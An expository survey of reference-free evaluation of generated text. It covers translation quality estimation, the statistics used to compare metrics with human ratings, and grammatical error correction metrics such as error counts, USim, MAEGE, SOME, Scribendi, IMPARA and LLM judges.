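# Evaluating generated text without references: why it is hard and what has been achieved

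## What it means to score a text without a reference

Natural language generation is the automatic production of text, such as translations, summaries, match reports written from tables of statistics, replies in a conversation, and corrected versions of learners' essays. Developers of these systems need to know how good the texts are, and in particular whether a new version writes better ones than the old. People can rate the texts, but that is slow and expensive, so since the early 2000s researchers have relied on automatic metrics, which are programs that take a text and return a number.

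Most metrics need more than the text itself. They also need a reference, which is a text that a person has written or checked and that counts as a correct answer to the same task. A reference-free metric does without one. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, write the two kinds as functions. With the symbols spelled out, they are:

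- reference-based: M(source, output, reference) → score
- reference-free: M(source, output) → score

The source is the system's input, such as a foreign sentence, a long document or a table, and the output is the text it produces. Some reference-based metrics ignore the source. Some reference-free metrics ignore it too, so they score only the output. Translation researchers usually call reference-free scoring "quality estimation".

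WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, runs public contests for translation systems and for the metrics that score them. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) give a short example in which the Italian source is "Non parliamo italiano" and the system's output is "I don't speak Spanish!". They score the output 25 out of 100 and correct it to "We don't speak Italian."

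If the corrected sentence serves as the reference, a reference-based metric compares two English sentences. They differ in "I" versus "We" and "Spanish" versus "Italian", and a program can find both differences without any knowledge of Italian. A reference-free metric has only the Italian sentence and the English output. To find the errors, it needs some representation of the facts that *parliamo* means "we speak" and that *italiano* does not mean "Spanish". A metric that takes only the output cannot find them, because "I don't speak Spanish!" is correct English.

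That last case separates two qualities that recur in every task. Fluency is whether the output reads as good language, and meaning preservation is whether it keeps what the source says. Translation researchers call meaning preservation adequacy, as in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025), which studies how it trades off with fluency. The Spanish sentence is fluent but doesn't preserve the meaning. A metric can measure fluency from the output alone, but to measure meaning preservation it needs something to compare the output with.

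### What a reference supplies, and what it costs

A reference is an independent solution to the task. The translator has already read the Italian, worked out who is speaking, and translated it into English, so the metric only has to compare English with English. The translator may make mistakes, but because they work independently of the system, they are unlikely to make the same ones.

Reference translations cost money. Zouhar and Bojar (2024), in *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics*, used four sets of Czech translations of the same English news text: two from ordinary agencies, one from a better agency and one from academic specialists in translation. For their budget calculations, they priced these at 1, 1, 2 and 3 units per segment, where a segment is one sentence or passage of the test set.

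References also take time to produce. At WMT in 2025, professional translators supplied them for 14 of the 16 language pairs. The organisers chose not to commission any for English to Italian, and the Maasai ones had not arrived when the evaluation began. The shortage was worse a year later. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten language pairs had no human reference of any kind. The task rules (WMT, 2026) therefore label each reference to show whether a person wrote it, a person edited it from machine output, or a machine produced it alone.

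A reference is only one of many valid answers. If the reference translation of an Italian sentence is "We don't speak Italian", then "None of us speaks Italian" is also acceptable, yet it shares just one word with the reference. "We don't speak Spanish" is wrong but shares three words out of four, so a metric that counts matching words will score it higher.

Zouhar and Bojar scored a single Czech machine translation of the headline "Three Scottish students named among Europe's best" against 13 different references, all of them good. Its scores on BLEU, a metric that counts the word sequences an output shares with its reference, ranged from 10 to 100 depending on the reference. The score of 10 came from what Zouhar and Bojar considered the best human translation, in which the translator had restructured the sentence. Scores on COMET, which compares numerical representations of meaning instead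 of words, also varied, from 78 to 131 on its own scale. Averaging over several references helps, with most of the gain reached by about seven per segment, but it requires paying for the additional translations.

### What the metric has to do instead

Without a reference, the metric has to do work that the reference's writer would have done, such as establishing what the Italian sentence means. This is easier than translating, because the metric can accept both "We don't speak Italian" and "None of us speaks Italian" without choosing between them. But it cannot reject "Spanish" without having processed *italiano* correctly. For a summary, the metric must determine which points in a long document deserve a place, which is a large part of summarising. Deutsch, Dror and Roth go further and argue that a reference-free metric is itself a generation model.

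A reference also carries information that is too obvious for anyone to write down, such as which language the translation should be in. Kanojia and colleagues found this when they tried to create substitutes for the missing 2026 references. They had seven models translate 3,277 documents under various prompts, scored every candidate with reference-free metrics, and kept the one with the best combined rank for each document. A language-identification program then flagged 154 of the selected translations as being in the wrong language. Nine were false alarms in which the program mistook Indonesian for Malay. The rest were mostly fluent Russian or Ukrainian where the task called for Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian. Of the 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian.

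With a human reference in Kazakh, any metric that matches words would have penalized output in the wrong language. Without one, the metrics had no effective check on the target language, and output in the region's largest languages scored higher because it was more fluent. Kanojia and colleagues had to add the language requirement by hand. They subtracted a penalty whenever the identifier reported the wrong language, which brought the number of wrong-language selections to zero.

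### What can stand in for the reference

*Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) surveys these metrics and sorts them by what they use as a proxy for quality instead of similarity to a reference.

One proxy is human ratings. Researchers train a model, called a learned metric, on outputs that people have scored, so that it can predict the score from the source and the output. Translation suits this approach because WMT gathers new ratings every year. For most other tasks, such ratings are scarce and expensive.

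When human ratings are scarce, developers can train a model on artificial ones. They can use a reference-based metric to score old data that has references, then train a reference-free model to reproduce those scores. They can also train a model to distinguish references, labeled "good", from damaged copies, labeled "bad". For example, removing one word from "We don't speak Italian" produces the bad copy "We speak Italian". The model then learns whatever differences separate the good texts from the bad ones, which may not be the differences people care about.

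A different approach tests the agreement between source and output directly, and it has many variants:

- **Embeddings.** A model turns source and output into lists of numbers, and the metric measures how close the two lists lie.
- **Reverse transformation.** A second system translates "I don't speak Spanish!" back into Italian, and the metric compares the result with the original sentence.
- **Question answering.** The metric poses a question such as "Which language do they not speak?" to source and output separately, and checks whether the answers match.
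- **Inference.** A model trained to recognise when one text implies or contradicts another decides whether the output follows from the source.
- **Key expressions.** The metric extracts names and objects from both sides and compares them. A stray "not" defeats this, since all the right names can appear in a false sentence.

This kind of agreement tests faithfulness. It does not detect rambling, repetition or rudeness, and it works poorly for story writing, because a story is supposed to contain things that the prompt did not. Metrics of this type therefore often come with a separate fluency score, such as the probability that a language model assigns to the output alone.

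Finally, another model can do the scoring. A translation model can compute the probability of "I don't speak Spanish!" given the Italian. It can also write its own translation, called a pseudo-reference, which the metric uses as if a person had written it. A large language model can also be prompted for a score, in which case it is called an LLM judge. Ito and colleagues note that small changes to the prompt's wording can alter a judge's scores, that judges tend to favour longer texts, and that commercial models change too often for results to be easily repeatable. The quality of pseudo-references depends on the model that writes them. When human raters scored the ones that Kanojia and colleagues had built, some matched the strongest systems in the contest and others scored up to 17 points lower on a 100-point scale.

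Ito and colleagues remark that reference-free evaluation is "by no means cost-free", and that seems right, since ratings cost money just as references do. The advantage is that one pays for the ratings only once, because a trained metric can score text generated from any new source, whereas every new test set needs new references. The only way to find out whether a metric trained on one kind of text still works on another is to compare its scores with people's.

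### Measuring agreement with people

Comparing metric scores with human ratings is called meta-evaluation. For most language pairs at WMT in 2025, annotators produced these ratings by marking the errors and then setting a slider between 0 and 100. For two pairs, they classified each error, and the score was calculated from the number of errors, typically by subtracting one point for each minor error and five for each major one.

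There are two levels at which to compare. At the segment level, one checks whether the metric agrees with people about individual sentences or passages. At the system level, one averages each system's scores over the whole test set and checks whether the metric agrees about which system is better. Here are four invented systems with their averages:

| System | Human rating | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
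| A | 80 | 66 |
| B | 78 | 74 |
| C | 74 | 70 |
| D | 40 | 30 |

Pearson correlation measures how closely the points lie to a straight line, from −1 to 1. Here it is 0.97, but without system D, which is clearly bad, the correlation among the other three systems is −0.33. The 0.97 reflects only the metric's ability to tell one bad system from three decent ones. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) objects to the practice at WMT because a single outlying system can create the illusion of a strong correlation or hide a real one.

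Kanojia and colleagues found that their three reference-free metrics agreed closely across all candidate translations, mainly because all three could separate usable translations from broken ones. But on the best translations of 2025, two of them differed widely in their correlation with human ratings, which was 0.50 for MetricX-24 and 0.07 for CometKiwi-XL.

Spearman correlation uses the ranks of the systems instead of their scores. If people rank four systems A, B, C, D and the metric ranks them B, C, A, D, the correlation is 0.40. Using ranks reduces the influence of outliers, but it also ignores the size of the differences between scores. Swapping two systems adjacent in rank lowers the correlation by the same amount whether they are nearly equal or very different in quality.

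Developers use a metric to choose between two systems, and pairwise accuracy is closer to that use. Four systems make six pairs. In four of them (the three that involve D, plus B over C), the system people prefer also has the higher metric score, so the metric's accuracy is 4/6, or 0.67. Kendall correlation is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total, which gives (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* that these are the same measure on different scales, since Kendall equals twice the pairwise accuracy minus one.

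Their own proposal, soft pairwise accuracy, also takes account of how sure each side is. For a pair of systems, one repeatedly swaps the two systems' scores at random, segment by segment, and counts how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one. That fraction is a p-value. Near 0, it indicates confidence that the first system is better; near 1, confidence that the second is; at 0.5, no detectable difference. The metric's credit for the pair is 1 − |p(human) − p(metric)|, and soft pairwise accuracy is the average credit over all pairs. With invented p-values for the same four systems:

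| Pair | p, human | p, metric | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| A and C | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| B and C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Each of A, B and C with D (three pairs) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 each |

The average is 0.78. The metric picks the wrong winner between A and B but still gets some credit, because people were not sure either. If it had picked A with a p-value of 0.01, ordinary pairwise accuracy would have given it full credit, but the soft version would have given it only 0.67 because that confidence was unwarranted.

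The same metric on the same dataset can therefore score anywhere from 0.33 to 0.97, so a reported "correlation with human judgement" means little unless the reader knows which coefficient was used and which systems were included. WMT has moved from Spearman (2007) to Pearson (2014) to pairwise accuracy (2021) to soft pairwise accuracy (2024), and Thompson and colleagues observe that these changes sometimes brought back old problems. Pairwise accuracy, for example, again ignored the size of differences. It was also coarse, giving 21 metrics only 11 distinct scores on one 2022 dataset. Soft pairwise accuracy is still in use, and *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) uses it as its main measure.

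### Good rankings from bad sentence scores

A metric that ranks systems well can still be unreliable on individual sentences. Suppose every output of system A is truly 5 points better than system B's output for the same source, and the metric's score for each output has a random error with a standard deviation of 20 points. On a single sentence, the metric scores the better output higher about 57% of the time, barely better than chance. When scores are averaged over 1,000 sentences, the standard deviation of the error in the difference falls to about 0.9 points, so the metric almost always ranks A above B.

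For the 2025 segment-level results, Lavie and colleagues compared different outputs for the same source and counted how often metric and annotator agreed on the better one, with an adjustment for ties. Claude 4, prompted as a judge without references, was in the second-best group of metrics at ranking systems but in the 31st of 38 groups at ranking segments. The much older chrF, which counts the character sequences an output shares with its reference, was in the fourth group for systems and the second for segments. Newer models have since replaced Claude 4, but averaging affects their scores in the same way. Someone who wants to pick a translation system and someone who wants to flag a bad sentence before a customer reads it may need different metrics.

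Averaging removes only random error. If a metric gives 8 extra points to everything one system writes, perhaps because that system writes longer sentences, averaging over a million sentences will not remove those points. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (Wei and Jia, 2021) describes metrics as biased but much less variable than human ratings, which are unbiased. Across 1,324 pairs of translation systems from 2016 to 2019, BLEU ranked the two systems differently from human raters in 14.1% of pairs, and bias accounted for 12.7 of those percentage points.

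Human ratings are also unreliable. Wei and Jia describe a case from WMT 2020 in which the human evaluation disagreed with most metrics about two systems, but a second human evaluation agreed with the metrics. They find that a metric can judge two systems more accurately than a small human study, especially when the systems are close in quality. Even a metric that returned the true quality of every system would therefore not reach a correlation of 1 with a finite set of ratings.

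System-level correlations are also uncertain because they are computed over few systems. A test set may hold thousands of sentences, but each system contributes only one data point, and there are often only a dozen or so systems. The textbook 95% confidence interval for a Pearson correlation r over n systems uses the Fisher transformation, which means computing arctanh(r), adding and subtracting 1.96/√(n − 3), and converting both results back with tanh. For r = 0.80 and n = 12, the interval runs from 0.42 to 0.94, which is too wide to show whether the metric is mediocre or excellent.

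Even that is probably too optimistic. The formula assumes normally distributed scores, which Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, did not find in their summarisation data. They tested the formula by computing 95% intervals for one metric on half the systems and documents. These intervals contained the system-level correlation from the other half only 72% to 87% of the time, depending on the dataset. Intervals from resampling systems and documents together contained it 82% to 98% of the time, and were wide for existing metrics. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) also reports wide intervals for summarisation metrics, though larger samples narrow them.

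Metrics can supplement human ratings instead of replacing them. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) have people rate a small share of the outputs and use the metric to score all of them. They estimate the difference between two systems from the metric's scores on the unrated outputs, then correct it by the discrepancy between the metric's scores and the human ratings on the rated ones. With a fixed weight on the metric's scores, the estimate is unbiased no matter how biased the metric is. A good metric reduces the number of human ratings needed. When unrated outputs are plentiful, the share of annotation saved is roughly the square of the correlation between human and metric score differences on individual segments, so a correlation of 0.63 saves about 40%. Because the correlation is squared, even a metric that correlates negatively with human ratings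 would save some annotation.

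## Counting grammar errors in corrected learner writing

A grammatical error correction system rewrites a faulty sentence, usually by someone writing in a second language, so that it is correct and means the same. Grammar checkers already exist for many languages, so a simple way to evaluate the output without references is to run a checker over it and count the errors. Napoles, Sakaguchi and Tetreault (2016) tried this in *There's No Comparison*, which they believed was the first reference-free evaluation of error correction.

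### Valid corrections that no annotator made

A learner wrote that people can now "contact with anyone" around the world. A system replaced "contact" with "communicate" and "anyone" with "people", giving "people now can communicate with people all over the world". Both changes are good, but none of the references contained them, so the output scored poorly on the two leading metrics. Its M2 score of 0.00 was in the bottom quarter of 15,000 outputs, and its GLEU score of 0.43 was in the bottom half.

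*Better Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction* (Dahlmeier and Ng, 2012) introduced M2, which breaks a correction into edits, such as "word → a word", and checks which of them an annotator also made. It computes 1.25·P·R / (0.25·P + R), where precision (P) is the share of the system's edits that match the annotator's and recall (R) is the share of the annotator's edits that the system found. This gives precision twice the weight of recall. *Ground Truth for Grammatical Error Correction Metrics* (Napoles, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2015) introduced GLEU, which counts the sequences of one to four words that the output shares with the reference and subtracts credit for source sequences that the output keeps but the reference changed.

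No edit matches in the "communicate" sentence, so precision, recall and therefore M2 are all zero. GLEU is higher because the output still shares most of its words with the references.

Even when a system makes the same fix as the annotators, it can get no credit if it puts the correction in a different place. In one of the 2015 examples, a learner had left out "be" before "communicating". The references have "may in actual fact be communicating", and one system wrote "may be in actual fact communicating". Human judges ranked this output best, but its M2 score was 0.00. Another system scored 0.39 for an output that fixed a spelling mistake but left the verb uncorrected and introduced a new error, "a fake accounts".

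More references would help, but a sentence with several errors can have very many valid corrections. The problem has persisted as systems have improved. In *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction*, Labib, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined corrections by GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and found that 73.76% of those that differed from the reference were as good or better.

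### Scoring the grammar of the output

Napoles and colleagues built three metrics that look only at the output. Two of them use the same formula:

score = 1 − (number of errors / number of tokens)

Tokens are words and punctuation marks. One version counts errors with e-rater, the Educational Testing Service's proprietary essay-scoring software. The other uses LanguageTool, an open-source proofreading program. The third metric is a ridge regression, a linear formula with a penalty that keeps its weights small. It predicts how grammatical a sentence is from features such as the number of misspellings and unknown words, the probability that a language model assigns to the sentence, and how well a parser can analyse it.

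Three systems' corrections of a sentence about genetic testing show how the error count works. Two of them leave misspellings such as "Genectic" and "possiblity". If the checker flags the misspellings and nothing else, the scores are:

| Output | Tokens | Misspellings | Error-count score | Rank by GLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24 | 2 | 1 − 2/24 = 0.92 | 1 |
| Second | 23 | 3 | 1 − 3/23 = 0.87 | 2 |
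| Third | 24 | 0 | 1 − 0/24 = 1.00 | 3 |

GLEU ranks the only correctly spelled output last. The annotators had overlooked the misspellings, so the references contained them too, and the system that fixed them lost credit for word matches. The annotators' oversights don't affect an error count, which also doesn't penalize "communicate with people". Both error-count metrics placed the correctly spelled output in the top quarter, and the regression placed it in the top half.

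### The test on twelve systems

To test whether the metrics ranked whole systems well, Napoles and colleagues used the outputs of 12 systems from the CoNLL-2014 shared task, a public contest in correcting essays by students in Singapore. Native speakers had ranked these outputs for Grundkiewicz and colleagues in 2015. The reference-based metrics had 20 references for each sentence, ten times as many as the contest had used. One of these metrics, I-measure, scores how much closer the output is to the reference than the unedited text is. Each system's score was the average of its sentence scores.

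| Metric | References | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLEU | 20 | 0.852 | 0.838 |
| Error count, e-rater | none | 0.852 | 0.829 |
| Error count, LanguageTool | none | 0.808 | 0.811 |
| Regression | none | 0.780 | 0.742 |
| I-measure | 20 | 0.769 | 0.753 |
| M2 | 20 | 0.648 | 0.641 |

The e-rater count tied with the best reference-based metric on ranks, and both error counts beat M2, the contest's official metric. LanguageTool's result is more surprising because it detects so few errors, roughly one for every seven sentences. Its average score was 1.00, and e-rater detected about 15 times as many errors in the same data. Such a sparse count is not very informative about a single sentence, but it can still separate systems when averaged over a test set of 1,312 sentences.

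Napoles and colleagues then mixed the two kinds of metric. For each sentence,

mixed score = (1 − λ) · grammar score + λ · reference-based score,

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. They tried 101 values of λ for each pair of metrics and reported the best. The e-rater count mixed with GLEU reached a Spearman correlation of 0.885, the highest figure in the study. It needed few references, since the correlation was still 0.878 with only one per sentence. LanguageTool mixed with GLEU reached 0.857. Mixing in M2 raised the regression from 0.780 to 0.852, but it raised the e-rater count only to 0.868 and did nothing for LanguageTool, where the best weight for M2 was zero.

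### How much the result supports

The figure of 0.885 is the best the mixture could have done on these systems, because Napoles and colleagues chose λ using the human ranking they were trying to predict. They call this value an oracle. The best λ also changed with the type of correlation being maximized. For e-rater and GLEU, it was 0.03 for Spearman and 0.27 for Pearson. A developer with new systems and no human ranking would not know which λ to use.

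The gain is also small. The reported Spearman values fit a ranking of 13 texts, presumably the 12 systems plus the unedited essays, which the human judges had also ranked. With 13 texts, swapping two systems in the metric's ranking can raise the correlation from 0.852 to 0.885 if they are two places apart in that ranking and three places apart in the human one. Napoles and colleagues acknowledge that none of the differences in the table is statistically significant.

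GLEU's top position is also doubtful, because averaging over sentences helped it. When Napoles and colleagues computed the metrics over the whole test set at once, as was then usual, GLEU fell to 0.725, M2 rose to 0.692, and I-measure fell from 0.769 to −0.055.

*A Reassessment of Reference-Based Grammatical Error Correction Metrics* (Chollampatt and Ng, 2018) compared the reference-based metrics again on the same human judgements, using only the contest's two official references. GLEU had a higher Pearson correlation than M2 (0.691 against 0.623), but M2 had a higher Spearman correlation (0.687 against 0.407). GLEU's lead on Pearson came from one very weak system. Without that system, GLEU's correlation fell to 0.500 and M2's to 0.593. A significance test suited to two metrics scored on the same systems could not establish that either was better.

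Chollampatt and Ng also report a mistake in GLEU's code that distorted earlier studies. Its developers fixed it only in June 2017. GLEU is supposed to penalise outputs shorter than the reference, but the code had a fraction upside down, so it multiplied the score of an output 10% too short by 1.11 instead of 0.89.

Some GLEU scores are strange even when the code is correct. Chollampatt and Ng give an example sentence in which "quizzes" wrongly takes the verb "makes". The unchanged sentence scores 0.392. Changing "makes" to "making", which is still wrong, raises the score to 0.735 because the reference also changes that word.

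This does not affect the e-rater count's own 0.852, which involves no references. But it weakens the claim that the count matches the best reference-based metric, since nobody could say with confidence which metric was best.

The results also come from one set of student essays. In *Enabling Robust Grammatical Error Correction in New Domains*, Napoles, Nădejde and Tetreault (2019) collected new human ratings for six newer systems on three other sets of text, but tested only metrics that use references. M2's Spearman correlation was 0.849 on another set of student essays, 0.699 on Yahoo Answers posts and 0.552 on Wikipedia sentences. They also trained a metric that combined the others. Its Pearson correlation on the CoNLL-2014 essays was 0.978 when its training data included those essays and −0.632 when they were left out.

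### A perfect score for an irrelevant sentence

The most serious weakness of the three grammar metrics is that they don't use the source text. A system that replaced every learner's sentence with the same grammatical sentence, such as "We don't speak Italian", would get a perfect score.

Napoles and colleagues recognized this problem and expected the reference-based part of the mixed score to prevent it. When they checked by scoring outputs against randomly chosen references, the mixed scores fell by 15% on average. The amount of protection depends on λ. If the irrelevant sentence gets 1 from e-rater and 0 from GLEU, its mixed score is 0.97 at λ = 0.03, the weight that produced the 0.885. Real outputs averaged 0.91 on e-rater and 0.52 on GLEU, for a mixed score of about 0.90, so the irrelevant sentence scores higher. At λ = 0.27, it scores 0.73, below the real outputs' average of about 0.80.

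A metric this easy to fool could still rank the 2014 systems well because they made far fewer changes than human annotators did and seldom altered the meaning. The human ranking therefore depended mainly on how many errors the systems left behind, so the test could not show how the metric handles differences in faithfulness. Later systems did differ in this way. One of the six rated in 2019 changed the meaning of 3.7% of sentences, for instance by dropping or replacing names and rare words, and the existing metrics penalised this less than people did.

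Researchers still use LanguageTool error counts to compare corrections by language models, as in *Exploring the Feasibility of Multilingual Grammatical Error Correction with a Single LLM* (2025). In one of its examples, a model called TowerLLM returned a commentary on its changes instead of the corrected text. LanguageTool found 12 mistakes in the commentary, all misplaced apostrophes. Without those mistakes, the commentary might have passed as a flawless correction.

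### Adding a check on meaning

Asano, Mizumoto and Inui (2017) added scores for fluency and meaning preservation to the grammar metrics. Fluency covers more than grammar. "I have twenty years" breaks no grammatical rule, but a native speaker would not say it to give their age. They found that the three scores together matched human scores better than the common reference-based metrics, and concluded that reference-free metrics could replace reference-based ones. The comparison has the weaknesses that Chollampatt and Ng identified in the 2016 study, including the lack of a suitable significance test. Asano and colleagues also said that the field still had no measure of meaning preservation designed for error correction.

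Choshen and Abend (2018) set out to supply one in *Reference-less Measure of Faithfulness for Grammatical Error Correction*. Their measure, USim, compares the semantic structure of the source with that of the output. It relies on an annotation scheme called UCCA, which divides a text into scenes (an action, a movement or a lasting state) and labels the parts of each scene, such as its participants. The result is a graph with words at the bottom and labelled links above them. USim works in four steps:

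1. Annotate the source and the output, by hand or with a parser.
2. Pair up their words by similarity of spelling, so that "gva" pairs with "gave".
3. Pair up the larger units according to how many paired words they contain.
4. Count the links that have the same label and lead to paired units.

Precision is the share of the output's links that have a match in the source, recall is the share of the source's links that have a match in the output, and USim is their harmonic mean. In one of the paper's examples, 7 of the correction's 9 links and all 7 of the source's links have a match, so USim is 2 · (7/9) · 1 / (7/9 + 1) = 0.875.

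Such a measure should give valid corrections high scores even when they reword a lot. Choshen and Abend tested this on six student essays. When one person annotated the essay and another annotated its correction, USim averaged 0.84. When two people annotated the same uncorrected essay, the score was 0.83, so correcting the grammar changed the structure no more than switching annotators did. When a parser replaced the annotators, valid corrections scored about 0.7.

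The measure should also give unfaithful corrections low scores. Ordinary systems changed too little to test this, so Choshen and Abend used five partly trained systems that sometimes deleted whole phrases. Four scored between 0.32 and 0.39 and the fifth scored 0.19, while human references for the same sentences scored 0.72 to 0.78. In one example, the learner wrote that a good student must work hard "to get the iede". The reference corrects "iede" to "idea", makes several other changes, and scores 0.71. One system's version changes fewer words but ends "work hard to get on", and it scores 0.33.

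These are gross distortions, and the experiment does not show that USim can detect subtle ones. The graph records who does what to whom, not what each word means, so replacing "Italian" with "Spanish" in "We don't speak Italian" would probably leave the structure intact and the score high. A correction that preserves the meaning can also change the score, because the parser handles misspelled words poorly and does not represent missing verbs.

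The later reference-free metrics SOME, Scribendi and IMPARA all compare the output with the source in some way, but *Reliability Crisis of Reference-free Metrics for Grammatical Error Correction* (Goto, Sakai and Watanabe, 2025) found these checks too weak to stop deliberately bogus corrections. The survey *Chinese Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) recommends using reference-free scores alongside reference-based ones, an approach similar to the 2016 mixture.

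### Testing metrics without human rankings

All the correlations for the 2014 systems depend on human rankings, and there are two independent sets of rankings for these systems. Choshen and Abend (2018), in *Automatic Metric Validation for Grammatical Error Correction*, computed each metric's Spearman correlation with both. M2 had 0.40 with one set and 0.70 with the other, GLEU 0.51 and 0.76, BLEU 0.46 and −0.13, and LanguageTool 0.36 and 0.62. LanguageTool's 0.36 was computed from the same judgements as its 0.808 in 2016. Choshen and Abend attribute the change in GLEU's figures to an update of its code, but that cannot explain the change in LanguageTool's.

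Their alternative, MAEGE, gets its rankings from corrections that annotators have already made. For example, one learner's sentence has three errors: "makes" for "make", "left" for "leave", and "life patten" for "pace of life". Applying none, some or all of the fixes produces eight versions. A version with two of the fixes is better than a version with only one of those two, so no one has to judge which is better. MAEGE never compares a version that fixes only "makes" with one that fixes only "left", since neither is clearly better.

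To imitate systems of different quality, Choshen and Abend built 11 sets of corrections, averaging 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10 fixes per sentence. They checked whether each metric ranked the sets in the right order. LanguageTool's Spearman correlation was 0.973, GLEU's was 0.736 and M2's was 0.060. Every metric did badly at ranking different versions of a single sentence. LanguageTool had the best Kendall correlation, at 0.222, followed by M2 at 0.213 and GLEU at −0.028.

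The 0.973 is weaker evidence for reference-free scoring than it appears, because the test suits an error counter almost perfectly. Each step up in quality removes an error, and no version changes the meaning in the way a machine might. Choshen and Abend give this as part of the reason for LanguageTool's success. MAEGE also treats all errors as equally bad, although readers find some worse than others.

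The choice of source sentence helps explain M2's 0.060. In the main experiment, the "source" given to a metric was a random version of the sentence, often one with some errors already fixed. M2 gives the lowest possible score to an output that leaves the source unchanged, however good the source is, so scores from different starting points are hard to compare. When Choshen and Abend always used the learner's original sentence as the source, M2 rose to 0.882 and GLEU to 0.945, while LanguageTool slipped to 0.836. This setup is closer to the 2014 contest, where systems made a few safe fixes to raw text.

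Because MAEGE can isolate single fixes, it also shows which ones raise a metric's score. On average, GLEU's score fell for 22 of the 27 types of correct fix, probably because the references seldom contained those changes. LanguageTool's score fell for fewer types, but it did not rise when a correction repaired subject–verb agreement. Choshen and Abend suspect that such gaps influence which corrections systems make. Developers who tune for M2 or GLEU have no reason to attempt fixes that do not raise those scores, and a human ranking of the resulting systems then tests the metrics only on the kinds of correction that already raise their scores.

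## Trained scorers for grammatical error correction

The error-count metrics from 2016 give full marks to any grammatical sentence, regardless of what the learner wrote. Three later metrics, SOME (Yoshimura et al., 2020), Scribendi (Islam and Magnani, 2021) and IMPARA (Maeda et al., 2022), also compare the output with the learner's sentence. SOME and IMPARA agree with human rankings of modern systems much more than M2 does. However, Goto et al. (2025) showed that all three give their highest scores to outputs that correct nothing.

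### How the three metrics compute a score

Write S for the learner's sentence and H for the system's correction. SOME is a weighted sum:

SOME(S, H) = 0.55 · G(H) + 0.43 · F(H) + 0.02 · M(S, H)

G stands for grammaticality, F for fluency and M for meaning preservation. To produce each score, Yoshimura and colleagues took a separate version of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, and trained it further on human ratings of corrected sentences. The scores normally fall between 0 and 1 but can slightly exceed 1. Only M uses the learner's sentence, and its weight is 2%.

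Scribendi uses perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. The model gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of these probabilities:

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose a language model gives the four words of "We don't speak Italian" probabilities of 1/10, 1/5, 1/20 and 1/10. The inverses multiply to 10,000, and the perplexity is the fourth root of that, 10. It would be the same if each word were one of 10 equally likely options. Grammatical errors produce improbable words, so correcting them usually lowers the perplexity. Replacing a rare word with a common one usually lowers it too, even if the rare word was right.

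Scribendi gives each correction one of three scores:

- 1 if H has a lower perplexity than S and their surface similarity is above 0.8
- 0 if H is identical to S
- −1 otherwise

The perplexity is computed with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Surface similarity compares only spelling. It is the larger of two ratios. The first reflects how many characters must change to turn S into H. The second is computed the same way after sorting the words of each sentence alphabetically, so word order does not affect this ratio. A system's score is the total over all sentences.

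IMPARA puts a quality score behind a filter:

IMPARA(S, H) = Q(H) if similarity(S, H) > 0.9, and 0 otherwise

IMPARA measures similarity by comparing BERT's numerical representations of the two sentences. Q is another version of BERT, trained without human ratings. Maeda and colleagues took learners' sentences with their corrections and measured how much the representation of the corrected sentence changes when one edit is left out. They used these measurements to label one version of a sentence as better than another. IMPARA therefore needs references for training, but not for scoring new outputs.

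Both similarity checks are pass or fail. A correction that barely clears the threshold gets the same score as one that clears it easily.

### Language models as judges

In *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluator for Grammatical Error Correction*, Kobayashi, Mita and Komachi (2024) gave an LLM a learner's sentence and several corrections of it, and asked the LLM to score each correction from 1 to 5.

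They did this in two ways. In LLM-S, the model receives each correction as a whole sentence. For example, a candidate correction of "You will be interesting in this job?" might be "Would you be interested in this job?". In LLM-E, the model receives the same candidate as a list of edits, which change "You" to "Would you", delete "will", and change "interesting" to "interested". Whole sentences draw attention to how the result reads, while edit lists draw attention to whether each change was right. Kobayashi and colleagues also tried prompts that named a criterion, such as fluency or meaning preservation.

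### The SEEDA benchmark

Kobayashi, Mita and Komachi (2024) also built the benchmark now used to test most of these metrics, in *Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction*. They took sentences from the CoNLL-2014 essays, which the 2016 test also used, but replaced the old systems with 12 neural ones, including GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022. They added the uncorrected text and two sets of human corrections, one with minimal edits and one rewritten for fluency.

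Three native speakers judged the same material twice. For SEEDA-E, the edit-based half of the benchmark, they marked the errors in the learner's sentence and decided which of a system's edits were valid and which errors those edits fixed. The researchers computed a score from the counts. For SEEDA-S, the sentence-based half, the speakers ranked whole sentences from best to worst. These rankings yield 5,347 pairwise comparisons of corrections.

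Judging a correction edit by edit can give a very different result from judging the whole sentence. One learner's question about people with a hereditary disease began with "Do one" and ended with "keep it a secret of infrom their relatives?" One system changed "Do" to "Should" and "of infrom" to "or inform", so the question became whether to hide the disease or tell the family. Another changed "Do" to "Does" and "of infrom" to "from", so it became whether people hide the disease from their family. The two corrections tied for first place when judged edit by edit, but when judged as whole sentences, the "Should" version came first and the "Does" version came last, in fifth place.

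Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Kappa between annotators was 0.41 for sentence-based judgements and 0.28 for edit-based ones. It was 0.71 and 0.61, respectively, when the same annotator judged the same sentences again. Kappa between one annotator's edit-based and sentence-based judgements was only 0.36.

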